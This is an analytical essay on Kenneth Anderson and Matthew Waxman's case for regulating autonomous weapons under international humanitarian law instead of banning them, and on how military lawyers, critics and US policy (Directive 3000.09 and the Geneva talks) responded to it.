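# The influence of Kenneth Anderson's case for regulating rather than banning autonomous weapons

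## The case against a ban, 2012–2013

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A few have served for years in narrow defensive roles. Some warships, for instance, carry systems that can select and fire at incoming missiles, because a salvo arrives faster than a crew can react. Governments, soldiers and campaigners disagree about what to do as the technology moves beyond such roles. Some want a treaty that prohibits these weapons. Others would govern them through international humanitarian law (IHL), the law on conduct in war, which already applies to every other weapon. Kenneth Anderson, an American law professor, argued from 2012 for a version of the second approach, mostly in papers he wrote with Matthew Waxman. Under their regulate-not-ban framework, states would not sign a prohibition treaty but would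 adapt IHL to the new weapons through legal reviews of weapons, national policy and norms that they gradually come to share.

In 2013 states agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva the following May under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Some governments have taken positions that resemble Anderson's, but this is weak evidence of his influence because other lawyers and the US Defense Department reached similar conclusions within months of him.

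Anderson teaches at American University in Washington. In the early 1990s he directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, which later led the call for a ban; *The Arms Project*, a chapter of the organization's annual report, lists him as director. Waxman is a law professor at Columbia who had held senior posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council.

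Anderson and Waxman (2012) first set out their view in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, a draft dated 5 April, before there was much of a campaign for a ban. They predicted that lethal autonomous machines would reach the battlefield in small steps, and urged the United States to help write the standards for them before international expectations became fixed. Policy Review (2012) published the article in its December issue.

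On 19 November, Human Rights Watch (2012) released "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report calling on governments to ban the development and use of "fully autonomous weapons" pre-emptively. Human Rights Watch argued that such weapons would lack the human qualities that check the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm they did would weaken the law's power to deter. Its initial evaluation was that these weapons could not comply with key principles of IHL, which implies that they are already illegal. Two days later the Defense Department issued its directive on autonomy in weapons, which set up a review process starting at research and development. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, Anderson called the two approaches "strongly incompatible" and sided with the department.

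The April 2012 draft had listed "directives by the Secretary of Defense" as one way to declare American policy, and the Defense Department issued a directive seven months later. The timing alone does not show that the draft influenced the directive. In April 2013, Anderson and Waxman published *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which cited the directive as an example of what they had in mind but claimed no part in it. The documented borrowing is from the directive, whose text supplied the paper's definition of an autonomous weapon system. *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* runs to some 12,000 words, was published by the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, and is the full statement of their case. It argues directly against a ban, which Anderson explained had not been the main subject of the 2012 article because Human Rights Watch had not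 yet launched its campaign.

### From automation to autonomy

Anderson and Waxman begin by predicting that weapons will move gradually from automation to autonomy, with no clear break between the two and no point at which anyone has to decide to build a killer robot. An automated machine carries out pre-programmed actions in a controlled setting, while an autonomous one generates its own actions to cope with a changing setting. For example, infantry securing a town might use small armed robots as scouts. At first the robot detects the signature of an enemy weapon and alerts an operator, who decides whether to shoot. In a later model the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. A still later model fires by itself and requests authorization only when the expected civilian damage exceeds a certain level. Each change has an ordinary military reason. An enemy can jam or hack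 the radio link, so designers remove it, and aircraft manoeuvre too fast for a pilot on the ground, so designers automate the response.

They also predicted that genuine autonomy would probably stay rare for the foreseeable future and appear where fast reactions required it. The early systems would mostly fight other machines or operate where there are few civilians. But someone, perhaps in China or Russia, would soon build and sell a weapon for city fighting that fires at any source of gunfire without regard for bystanders. They thought the United States needed international norms as well as better machines because a lawful weapon for that setting is much harder to make than an unlawful one.

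Anderson and Waxman call the process inevitable and deny that this is "a veiled threat in the guise of a prediction". But they show only that automation in general is close to unstoppable, since its uses in cars, hospitals and financial markets would drive it forward even if armies did not. Building weapons that choose human targets is a smaller and more deliberate step. They report no known American plans to remove people from the decision to fire a drone's weapons, and if autonomy will be rare and confined to special needs, it is less clear that states could not agree to forgo some of it.

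### Weapons law and targeting law

Anderson and Waxman then turn to the legal requirements a weapon must meet before use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to conduct a weapons review when they develop or acquire a weapon. The review examines whether IHL or any other applicable rule would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but has long conducted such reviews, and Anderson and Waxman think it very likely accepts the duty as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. They report that Defense Department lawyers have rejected weapons, including blinding lasers in the 1990s.

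The review applies two rules from weapons law, which concerns the weapon itself. One forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning they cannot be aimed at a specific target and are as likely to hit civilians as combatants. The paper cites this rule as "Article 54(b)(4)" of the protocol, a misprint for Article 51(4); the 2012 draft had cited Article 51 correctly. The other forbids weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, such as a warhead full of glass fragments that surgeons cannot find with X-rays. Neither rule mentions who or what selects the target. An autonomous system passes both if it receives good enough information to aim at a lawful target and carries an ordinary munition. This is the basis for the paper's central legal claim that autonomy does not make a weapon unlawful in itself.

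Each attack with a weapon that has passed the review must still comply with targeting law, chiefly the rules of distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Programmers could approach distinction by starting with a short list of clear targets, such as anything firing at the robot, and expanding it. Proportionality is harder to program. In theory, the machine estimates the civilian harm and the military advantage, subtracts one from the other and compares the result with some standard of "excessive". But subtraction needs a common unit, and Anderson and Waxman admit that the comparison is "apples and oranges" and that no accepted formula settles particular cases, for people or for machines. Judgments about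 distinction and proportionality also involve probability, so somebody has to decide how confident the system must be before it fires.

For the near term, they propose avoiding the problem. They predict that responsible states will give early systems "hard rules" that forbid the weapon to fire, or require it to query a human operator, if it identifies any person within a specified radius of the target.

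Suppose a military installs the same targeting system in an underwater vehicle and a ground robot. The system recognises enemy machines by their sensor signature and fires a guided munition at them, but if it detects people within 200 metres of the target, it holds fire or calls an operator. (The distance is invented, as the paper gives none.) Both versions have the same status under weapons law because the system can be aimed and the munition is conventional. When the target is an uncrewed enemy submersible, distinction is manageable, though a research vessel might still confuse the sensors. Expected civilian harm is close to zero, so even a modest military advantage satisfies proportionality, and the radius rule rarely applies. In a crowded city, the target might be a remotely operated gun on a roof above a market. The system would have to tell the gun from metal objects on other roofs,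 then weigh the gun's destruction against the harm to people below. In 2013, engineers were far from being able to program that weighing even in outline. The radius rule makes it unnecessary because the system doesn't fire on its own when people are nearby. This keeps the system within the law but makes it nearly useless in the city.

The rule covers "any person", including enemy soldiers, so a weapon that obeys it cannot fight infantry. The question of machines killing people goes unanswered because it does not arise. The rule also depends on sensors detecting people. In a packed street they need to find only one person out of hundreds to stop the shot, but they may miss a lone civilian behind a wall. A lawyer reviewing the system would want to know how often it misses people, and in what conditions, before approving it for use on land. Anderson and Waxman insist on this kind of testing.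 In their scheme, approval always depends on the circumstances of use, so one system may be lawful at sea and unlawful in a town.

### Four objections

Critics of autonomous weapons objected to autonomy itself, whatever the environment. Their first objection was that machines will never be able to apply distinction and proportionality, or have the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier from shooting. Anderson and Waxman treat this as a prediction about technology. They concede that it may come true, but argue that research into machine decision-making was only a couple of decades old and gave no basis for saying "never". They add that machines should be compared with real soldiers, who misjudge targets out of fear, panic and vengeance.

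Anderson made the point more rudely on a law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. He asked whether Human Rights Watch's prediction covered fifty years or two hundred, and suggested it was odd for an organization that so often documents what frightened or vengeful soldiers do to rest its case on human feeling. He then said his opponents would have a better argument if they stopped predicting and invoked the precautionary principle, under which whoever introduces a risky technology must first show that it will do no harm. He thought this argument was also wrong, but not absurd like the original.

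These arguments work well against "never" but less well against "not for a very long time", which is close to what Anderson and Waxman believed about fighting in cities full of civilians. Uncertainty also weakens their own case, because the lives that better machines might save are a forecast too. At one point they qualify the expected gains with "assuming there are any such gains".

A second objection holds that taking a human moral agent out of the decision to kill is wrong in itself, however well machines perform. Anderson and Waxman call this difficult to address, since one either accepts the principle or does not. They expect intuitions to shift as people entrust their lives to driverless cars and surgical robots, and they ask at what point in the gradual move toward automation a weapon would become impermissible. They propose a different principle, that whatever selects and fires at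 a target must be able to meet the requirements of the laws of war, and that whether it is a person or a machine is morally incidental. Anderson debated the point publicly with Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who thinks the human being is essential. Both positions rest on moral conviction, so evidence that a machine is accurate is unlikely to persuade someone who believes that a person has a right not to be killed by one.

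Another objection concerns accountability. If a machine does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it is unclear whether to blame the soldier who let it run, the commander who chose it or the engineer who programmed it. Anderson and Waxman answer that some people will still be responsible for grossly improper design or deployment, and that programmers' value judgments will be in computer code that others can examine. Their main reply is that criminal trials of individuals are only one way to enforce IHL, and not the most effective one. They argue that the law protects people best when it binds a whole side in a war, through its planning, rules of engagement and weapons reviews, and that it would be a mistake to give up real reductions in harm so that there is always a person to prosecute.

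In 2012 Anderson and Waxman had been less comfortable about the question of responsibility. A long footnote in their draft discusses British military doctrine, which places responsibility on the last person to authorize an activity. They doubted this would work with fast and opaque machines, because they thought courts would either excuse anyone who had relied on the design or impose a liability so strict that nobody would enforce it. The 2013 paper avoids that dilemma by shifting to collective responsibility, but the victims of a particular attack can then blame a state and possibly no individual.

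The last objection was that weapons which spare a country's own soldiers, and civilians too, make it easier for leaders to go to war. Anderson and Waxman reject this objection most firmly. They argue that withholding protection from soldiers and civilians to make politicians hesitate amounts to holding those people hostage. The objection also applies to remotely piloted drones, to high-altitude bombing before them, and to anything else that makes fighting less risky, while the amount of war depends on much larger causes. The hostage argument is strong where civilians are concerned, but weaker for a state that can attack at no risk to its own people, because that state loses a restraint that used to protect the other side.

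### Against a treaty

Anderson and Waxman did not think a treaty would work even if one of these objections were sound. The states most likely to build autonomous weapons would be the least likely to join. Those willing to join would fail to agree on what to prohibit, because the human role shrinks gradually and no one can say exactly when a highly automated weapon becomes autonomous. Members could cheat easily because the same technology has civilian uses. And if a ban extended to research, later generations would never learn how the technology could have protected civilians.

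Before he opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, Anderson had helped draft a protocol banning all antipersonnel mines. His former colleague Stephen Goose records in *International Law and Anti-Personnel Land Mines* (1996) that Anderson wrote it with Monica Schurtman in May 1994, while both were at Human Rights Watch. Goose argued that a flat prohibition is easier to follow, monitor and enforce than a patchwork of restrictions, and that the stigma it creates reduces production and use. Most states agreed to ban antipersonnel mines in the Ottawa Convention of 1997, but by 2013 Anderson and Waxman were describing that treaty as "very much the exception".

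In the 2012 draft, Anderson and Waxman explained that the chemical and biological weapons conventions work largely because everyone understands what the forbidden weapon is, so the treaties only have to control the ingredients. A treaty on autonomy, by contrast, would have to define what it forbade while the technology was still changing. This is a better argument than their appeal to history, because the record is mixed even in their own account. Bans on submarines and military aircraft eroded, but the ban on poison gas has mostly held, and they credit the ban on blinding lasers in part to officers who disliked the weapon.

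Anderson and Waxman also consider a treaty that would regulate autonomous weapons rather than ban them, for example by stating how much automation is presumptively acceptable in naval combat between machines. They object to negotiating one too soon, because the rules would be either specific and quickly obsolete or durable but empty. They think it "more prudent" to let less formal processes go first, which leaves room for a regulatory treaty later. A page later, however, they call ambitions for a treaty "regulating or prohibiting" these weapons misguided, and most of their reasons, which concern definitions and cheating, would count against a regulatory treaty at any date. They do not make clear which of the two positions they hold.

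Anderson and Waxman also opposed a temporary halt. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended that states declare national moratoria on aspects of these weapons. Anderson and Waxman replied in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a post on the national-security law site Lawfare, that a moratorium would run into the same trouble over definitions as a ban and attract the states with the least to give up. They credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most advocates of a ban did, but objected strongly to giving UN human rights bodies the lead.

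### What they wanted instead

Anderson and Waxman's alternative to a ban starts inside the Pentagon, where they want lawyers to work with engineers from the research stage, because once a government has spent heavily on a design, legal review tends to become a search for justifications. They think the United States should then publish the principles it applies, as it had done with its policies on cluster munitions and landmines, and compare practice with NATO members and technologically advanced Asian allies. For reaching other countries, their model is the Tallinn Manual, in which legal experts commissioned by a NATO-accredited centre worked out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. A similar group could do the same for autonomous weapons, or at least make the disagreements public. Advocacy groups and the Red Cross would press governments to disclose how they conduct their reviews.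 In time the American standards might become the basis for export controls.

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle, and the two authors accept that the proposal "risks papering over enormous practical and policy difficulties". Armed forces will not publish code or test results, so the two suggest disclosing procedures, standards and metrics but sharing results only with allies. Outsiders would then know what the reviewers had tested a weapon for but would have to trust them about the results, which is a lot to ask of states that are not allies.

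They opposed inaction as well as a ban. In both papers they reject as short-sighted the view that it is too early to debate rules for weapons that barely exist, arguing that the time to act is before designs, and opinions about them, have "hardened". They also reject a more hawkish form of waiting, in which the United States avoids commitments until it knows what it needs. Their reply is that decisions about research are already being made and norms take years to form, so a government that waits may find that others have written them.

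Anderson and Waxman shared part of the existing-law position, the view that current IHL, properly applied, is enough without a new binding treaty, but they added a programme of work to adapt that law. In the conclusion of their 2013 paper, they wrote that existing legal norms are "sufficiently robust to enable us to address the new challenges". That sentence sounds the most like a defence of the status quo, but the next one is about the best way to adapt those norms. On Lawfare that spring, they described existing law as a set of baseline requirements and said the question was how to regulate autonomous weapons, not whether to. In October, in The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, they denied that such weapons "warrant no special regulation". The same article welcomed the British government as an ally that had answered calls for a ban by declaring existing law a strong framework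 and favouring common standards. They presented this as agreement and did not suggest that the government had got the idea from them.

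## How military lawyers and critics took up the argument, 2013–2021

While Anderson and Waxman were writing for policy makers and general readers, the lawyer Michael Schmitt was preparing a more technical reply to Human Rights Watch. Schmitt chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College and was general editor of the Tallinn Manual, which Anderson and Waxman took as a model. In February, Schmitt (2013) called a ban "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) expanded the argument that May in *Out of the Loop*. Jeffrey Thurnher was an army lawyer who taught at the college, and both men wrote in a personal capacity.

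### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt's main charge was that Human Rights Watch had confused two questions. One is whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, as biological weapons are, even against enemy troops. The other is whether somebody has used a lawful weapon unlawfully, as when a soldier shoots a civilian with a rifle. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were inaccurate, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. It broke the law by firing them at cities, where they could not reliably hit military targets.

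Schmitt separates weapons law from targeting law much as Anderson and Waxman do, but he goes further. He concludes that a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may still be a lawful weapon, because some battlefields have no civilians on them. His examples are an attack on tanks in remote desert and warships operating far from shipping routes. Whether the weapon is lawful depends on its intended use. An antipersonnel system designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not make that distinction. One meant for areas without civilians needs a limit, such as a short range or a programmed boundary, that keeps it there. Schmitt and Thurnher add that it arguably needs a time limit as well, since few areas stay free of civilians for long.

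This is a good answer to the claim that autonomy makes every such weapon illegal. It is a weaker argument against the campaign for a treaty, because a campaigner can accept that current law permits a weapon and want to change the law for that reason.

On proportionality, Schmitt was more willing than Anderson and Waxman to let a machine fire when the attack was expected to kill civilians. They had predicted "hard rules" that would stop an early system from firing on its own if anyone was near the target. Schmitt started from a procedure that American forces already used to predict civilian casualties from a weapon's precision, its blast and the likely number of people in nearby buildings. He had no doubt that a machine could run this calculation. But proportionality also requires judging the military advantage, and he thought machines unlikely to do that well in the near future. A human would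 therefore make the judgment beforehand and program a maximum civilian loss for each type of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that in intense fighting, it would generally be reasonable to set the limit for an enemy tank at one civilian.

Suppose a commander sets that limit and launches the system. It finds a tank beside a farmhouse, estimates that a strike would kill two people inside, and holds fire. If the tank belongs to a large column, destroying it brings a greater advantage, and Schmitt and Thurnher expect that later software will raise the limit by itself. With a limit of three, the system fires. (The farmhouse and the limit of three are invented.)

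The comparison is easy to program, but the number is hard to choose because the commander must set it before knowing which tank the system will find or how the battle will have changed. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the law requires reasonableness, not perfection, and that a commander who thinks the limit is wrong that day can reprogram the system or decline to use it. They also conclude that human operators, not software, will make the subjective judgments the law requires, but this conclusion is harder to defend once the software can raise its own limit.

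Schmitt considers a different rule the key to the controversy. Attackers must take feasible precautions, which include choosing the means likely to do least harm to civilians without giving up military advantage. If a remotely piloted aircraft could do the same job with less civilian harm, the law would forbid using the autonomous system instead. But sometimes the autonomous system would do less harm. A ban would remove that option, and the attacker could then lawfully use the more harmful weapon as long as the strike was proportionate. Anderson and Waxman had argued that it was morally wrong to give up the lives better machines might save, and Schmitt shows how those lives could be lost lawfully. Like theirs, his argument depends on the forecast that such machines could reduce harm. He also admits that the rule is elastic, because it depends so much on which other weapons are feasible to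 use.

Schmitt cites two disasters as evidence that people misjudge targets. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots made a close visual pass of two American helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and destroyed them. Both cases show that human control does not guarantee a correct identification, but not that a machine would have done better. Detecting that an aircraft is climbing, as the Vincennes's computers did, is a much smaller task than recognising it as an airliner.

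### What Schmitt left out

Anderson and Waxman's case is wider than Schmitt's, since they also argue from states' incentives and propose a diplomatic programme for spreading American standards. Schmitt describes the Pentagon's directive with approval and predicts that no state will seriously consider a ban until governments better understand the weapons' military value and the harm they would do to people. Unlike Anderson and Waxman's objections, his view that a ban is premature leaves open the possibility of one later.

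The two accounts differ most on weapons reviews, on which the regulate-not-ban framework depends. Schmitt describes a narrow review, in which the lawyer considers the weapon's intended use in the abstract and normally leaves out proportionality and precautions because they depend on the circumstances of each attack. He doubts that reviews will impede the development of autonomous weapons as a class. If he is right, reviews as states now conduct them cannot provide most of the regulation, and Anderson and Waxman's proposal works only if governments make reviews much more demanding.

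### Who borrowed from whom

The dates do not suggest that Schmitt and Thurnher took their position from Anderson and Waxman. Thurnher published an article on the legal implications of fully autonomous targeting in the military journal Joint Force Quarterly in October 2012, before Human Rights Watch issued its report and Policy Review printed Anderson and Waxman's essay, though their draft dated from April. Schmitt's reply cites the essay in a footnote listing works on legality, along with Thurnher's article and a 2011 article by Markus Wagner. *Out of the Loop* has a similar list. Neither footnote credits Anderson and Waxman with the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses. Thurnher (2013) cited Schmitt's forthcoming reply when he separated weapons law from targeting law in *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that January.

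Anderson and Waxman did not need Schmitt for the basic point either, since their April 2012 draft already cited the protocol's rule on indiscriminate weapons. Schmitt quotes the distinction from a 2010 textbook by Yoram Dinstein, an authority on the law of war. Most likely, these lawyers had learned the same doctrine and independently applied it to the same new weapon.

On the technical law, Anderson borrowed more clearly from his allies among the military lawyers than they did from him. Anderson and Waxman's April 2013 paper cites both Schmitt and Thurnher. It also shares some details with their earlier work, but these are weak evidence of borrowing. Thurnher had used the example of a warhead full of glass in January, but he called it a classic. Schmitt had concluded in February that the law was "sufficiently robust", a phrase that also appears in Anderson and Waxman's conclusion, but lawyers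 often use it. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman's *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) provides better evidence. A footnote states that its treatment of indiscriminate weapons generally follows Schmitt and Thurnher and another specialist, William Boothby. The paper also adds a rule of weapons law that the 2013 paper had not listed, against weapons whose effects nobody can control, and cites Schmitt and Thurnher for it.

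### Three levels of adaptation

The new co-author, Daniel Reisner, had headed the Israeli military's international law department before joining a private firm. The article appeared in the Naval War College's journal, International Law Studies, after the first Geneva meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. It presented Anderson and Waxman's proposal to the military lawyers who would have to carry it out, and made it more specific by calling for states to adapt the law at three levels at the same time.

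Anderson and his colleagues think that "some form of international instrument" will probably be necessary eventually. At a minimum, it would confirm that IHL governs autonomous weapons, that they are not inherently illegal and that states must review them. It could also specify what commanders need to know before deploying one and set design rules, such as a human override, a self-disabling mechanism or a minimum standard for sensors. States could write a new treaty, add a protocol to the CCW, or produce a manual like the Tallinn Manual but with more government involvement. Anderson and his colleagues consider the last option especially suitable.

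In 2013 Anderson and Waxman left unclear whether they would ever accept a treaty regulating these weapons. In their work with Reisner they accept one, provided that it comes late and mostly codifies what states already do. They fear that starting formal negotiations too early will lock governments into rigid positions. But an agreement that waits for practice to converge will mainly record the practice of the countries that build the weapons first, a drawback they do not discuss. Those countries would be more likely to obey it, though the rest would have little say in its contents.

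The second level is national. Each government would issue its own rules and publish the general policy, and the three authors cite the Pentagon's directive as a step in this direction. The third level consists of manufacturers and armed forces. Companies need to know what they should not build, while armies need operating procedures and rules of engagement. Lawyers and engineers would turn legal duties into testable requirements. In 2014 this was still only a goal, and the article quotes a Red Cross report that found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems.

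Anderson and colleagues also concede that, as machine learning develops, people may be unable to predict what a system will do, follow its reasoning at the time, or reconstruct it afterwards. This point was less prominent in the earlier debate. They think it changes little, because soldiers already use equipment whose inner workings they do not understand and need only know what it can and cannot do. That argument is reasonable for a missile that behaves in service as it did in testing, but less reassuring for a system that keeps learning, because the test results may no longer apply to the weapon the commander is using.

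The legal basis for weapons reviews was insecure. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol that requires them. Schmitt argued that customary law obliges every state to review new weapons. Anderson and his co-authors, two of whom had been government officials, note in another footnote that neither country appears to have said officially whether each part of the requirement is customary law. Both countries conduct reviews, but if they do so only as a matter of policy, they could change or end the practice.

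### Why not cyber-weapons?

Anderson (2017) returned to the subject alone in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?*, published in the 2016 volume of a Temple University law journal. He asked why governments were discussing a treaty on weapons that he called hypothetical but showed little interest in one on cyber-weapons, which existed, had been used and were spreading fast.

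Anderson places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to break with existing weapons law. Israel's Iron Dome and American ship defences already react faster than people can think, so the operator's power to intervene is partly nominal. Government lawyers have reviewed such systems for years, and nobody seriously disputes that they are legal in the settings they were built for. He worries that commanders will trust future systems more than they should and use them for targeting that the systems cannot do lawfully. He accepts that reviewers will have to learn reliability engineering and think about error in terms of probability. But he sees no evidence that the review process, which has adapted to earlier technologies, cannot adapt to this one.

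The acceptance of defensive systems is weak support for this confidence, because those systems shoot at rockets and missiles and don't choose human targets. The comparison with cyber-weapons can also support the other side. In 2014 Anderson and his co-authors had described the years before deployment as a rare and probably short-lived chance to get the rules right, and had used cyber warfare as their example of a field where the law was struggling to keep up. A supporter of a treaty could cite that example as the reason to hurry.

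### Control, dignity and accountability

In 2013 Article 36, a British group named after the protocol's rule on weapons reviews, argued that decisions to kill require "meaningful human control". This gave critics a demand that did not depend on predicting that machines would always fail. The phrase became a major theme of the Geneva meeting in May 2014.

Anderson and colleagues object first that such a standard would be hard to enforce. A system that a person supervises may have the same hardware as one that nobody supervises, and engineers can reprogram one into the other. Whether the supervisor makes any difference depends on training, staffing and the pace of the fighting, none of which an inspector can see by looking at the weapon. It is also unclear what counts as a lethal decision, since a system that attacks a tank is aiming at a machine with people inside. This makes a treaty harder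 to draft. It also makes Anderson and Waxman's own prediction that early systems would mostly fight other machines less reassuring if those machines have crews.

They also reject the principle of meaningful human control, repeating their view that an attack should be judged by whether it complies with the law, not by whether the attacker is "a 'who' or a 'what'". Anderson later argued that the principle is redundant if it requires nothing beyond existing law. If it requires more, usually in the name of human dignity, a person could have to make the decision even where a machine would kill fewer civilians, which he considers gravely inconsistent with a body of law concerned with the effects of weapons. This is a strong objection to the claim that current law already contains the principle, but a weaker one to adding it by treaty, because states are free to add protections that the existing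 rules do not imply.

Schmitt thought Human Rights Watch's objection about accountability rested on a false premise, that no human is responsible when no human controls the attack. Whoever programs a system to commit war crimes is responsible for them. So is an operator who sends a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into an area where they mix, and so are commanders who knew, or in some cases should have known, about such conduct and did nothing. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that humans "will always be accountable". But in each of their examples, someone did something wrong. It is harder to say who is accountable when a system passes its review, a careful commander sends it to a suitable place, and it kills civilians for reasons nobody could have foreseen. The unpredictability that Anderson, Reisner and Waxman conceded makes that case more likely. Anderson and Waxman's 2013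 answer, which relied on the responsibility of the state, was more candid.

Human Rights Watch answered opponents of a ban in *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) and again in *Making the Case* (2016), and continued to argue from both accountability and dignity. The law professor Rebecca Crootof argued instead, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), that autonomous weapons were already in use and called for new international regulation. Her later article *War Torts* (2016) proposed making states liable for serious harm that such weapons cause, even when no individual has committed a crime. This would give legal form to the state responsibility on which Anderson and Waxman relied, but through new law. Anderson cites Crootof's 2015 article in his piece on cyber-weapons, on the danger of trusting computers too much. When he calls autonomous weapons hypothetical in that piece, he does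 not address her claim that they already exist, although he says a few pages later that some defensive systems are fully autonomous in practice.

### One side of a two-sided debate

By this time legal scholars were treating Anderson and Waxman as standard representatives of the case against a ban. Duncan Hollis, in *Setting the Stage* (2016), and Christopher Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law* (2017), both cite Human Rights Watch for one pole of the debate and Anderson and Waxman for the other, though these citations do not show that the pair had persuaded anyone. Hollis also had a connection to Anderson, who thanks him in the cyber-weapons article in connection with a meeting on emerging weapons at Temple.

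Anderson and Waxman also helped to define the sides of a debate in which they took part. They wrote the chapter on autonomous weapons in the Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology, a reference work for readers outside military law. *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (Anderson and Waxman, 2017) describes a debate running since 2012 between people who would regulate these weapons under existing law and opponents who want a pre-emptive treaty ban. Crootof belongs to neither group. Their article with Reisner does not fit neatly into either group, since it starts from existing law but expects an international agreement that might one day require every autonomous weapon to have an off switch.

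## United States policy and the first Geneva talks, 2012–2023

Anderson and Waxman addressed most of their advice to the US government, so their influence should be easiest to find in American policy. By 2023 that policy resembled the regulate-not-ban framework in most respects. But much of it was older than the framework, as they acknowledged in their first draft in April 2012. They forecast that the human role in firing weapons would slowly diminish, and added in a footnote that this was "approximately the view" of a 2009 Air Force plan for unmanned aircraft. Under that plan, people would move from making certain decisions to monitoring machines that carried them out.

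The weapons reviews at the centre of their proposal were even older, as the Department of Defense has required them since 1974. Responding to questions from a Stockholm research institute, the department said it conducts them as a matter of its own policy, which requires an authorized lawyer to review any weapon it intends to buy.

Directive 3000.09 on autonomy, issued in November 2012, added another layer of approval to that system. In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the Geneva talks, the United States traced the directive to a departmental working group that had studied how the armed forces already used autonomy, what they had learned from it and how they might use it in future. Such work takes months, so it had probably begun before Anderson and Waxman's draft appeared in April 2012. The officials may have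 read the draft, but the paper mentions no outside scholars.

### What the directive requires

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. The United States later explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of fighting and even the particular function of the weapon. The Phalanx gun on American warships hits incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could, so less human involvement may be more appropriate there. Judgment also differs from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve any strike a computer recommends has control of the weapon but exercises little judgment.

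A standard this flexible can cover weapons nobody has designed yet. It also gives outsiders very little basis for saying that a particular weapon violates it.

The directive's other requirements are more concrete. Testers must assess a system under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it, and look for unanticipated behaviour. Operators must be trained and have controls they can readily understand. If a system cannot finish an engagement in the time its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions, because circumstances can change after launch. A ceasefire, for example, would make an attack on an authorized target unintended.

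Senior officials must approve a weapon that uses autonomy in a new way before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field it. Exempt systems include weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attack, as long as they do not select people as targets. In their 2013 paper, Anderson and Waxman predicted that early autonomous systems would mostly fight other machines. By then, the Defense Department's rules already favored such systems.

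Critics noticed that the directive regulated autonomous weapons but still permitted them. Within days, the international relations blog Duck of Minerva published *Parsing the DoD's Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2012), which started from the same treaty articles as Anderson and Waxman but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The post argued that there was a strong case against autonomous weapons, as the department defined them, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks with weapons whose effects nobody can limit. The requirement to stop when time runs out partly addresses this objection, since it limits how long a weapon can keep choosing targets.

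The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and strengthened that answer. A system must now complete its engagements within an intended geographic area as well as an intended time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Schmitt and Thurnher had argued for both kinds of limit in 2013. Systems that use artificial intelligence must also comply with the department's ethical principles for AI, according to the Department of Defense announcement, and a new working group advises on the reviews. The department said it updated the directive because the technology had advanced. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted an official who expected AI to play a growing role, though not in every autonomous weapon.

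*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* notes that the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system now refers to an "operator", where the old one referred to a "human operator". The directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the new wording does not remove the human from the definition.

### The American papers in Geneva

In December 2016 the members of the CCW created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to examine autonomous weapons and identify the rules that apply to them. According to an overview on Lawfare, it first met from 13 to 17 November 2017. The papers the United States sent to that meeting and to many later ones are its fullest public statement of how it thinks IHL governs autonomy.

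The United States started from the position that existing law could regulate autonomous weapons. In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), it called the law of war "a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Lawyers commonly use this wording, but the substance is close to Anderson and Waxman's view. The paper holds that autonomy does not make a weapon illegal in itself, and that most questions about targeting depend on the facts of a particular operation. It adds that if engineers can program how a weapon will behave in combat, lawyers can consider some targeting questions while the weapon is still in development. Anderson and Waxman would have welcomed this point, since they wanted lawyers to work with engineers from the start.

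Anderson and Waxman thought a treaty would fail partly because no one could say where automation ends and autonomy begins. The United States also distrusted definitions, and in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) it recommended identifying the characteristics of these weapons instead of negotiating a definition. But its objection went further than theirs. Anderson and Waxman distinguished automation from autonomy by what the machine can do, while the United States repeated in 2024 that defining the sophistication of a machine's intelligence puts the emphasis in the wrong place, because the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do.

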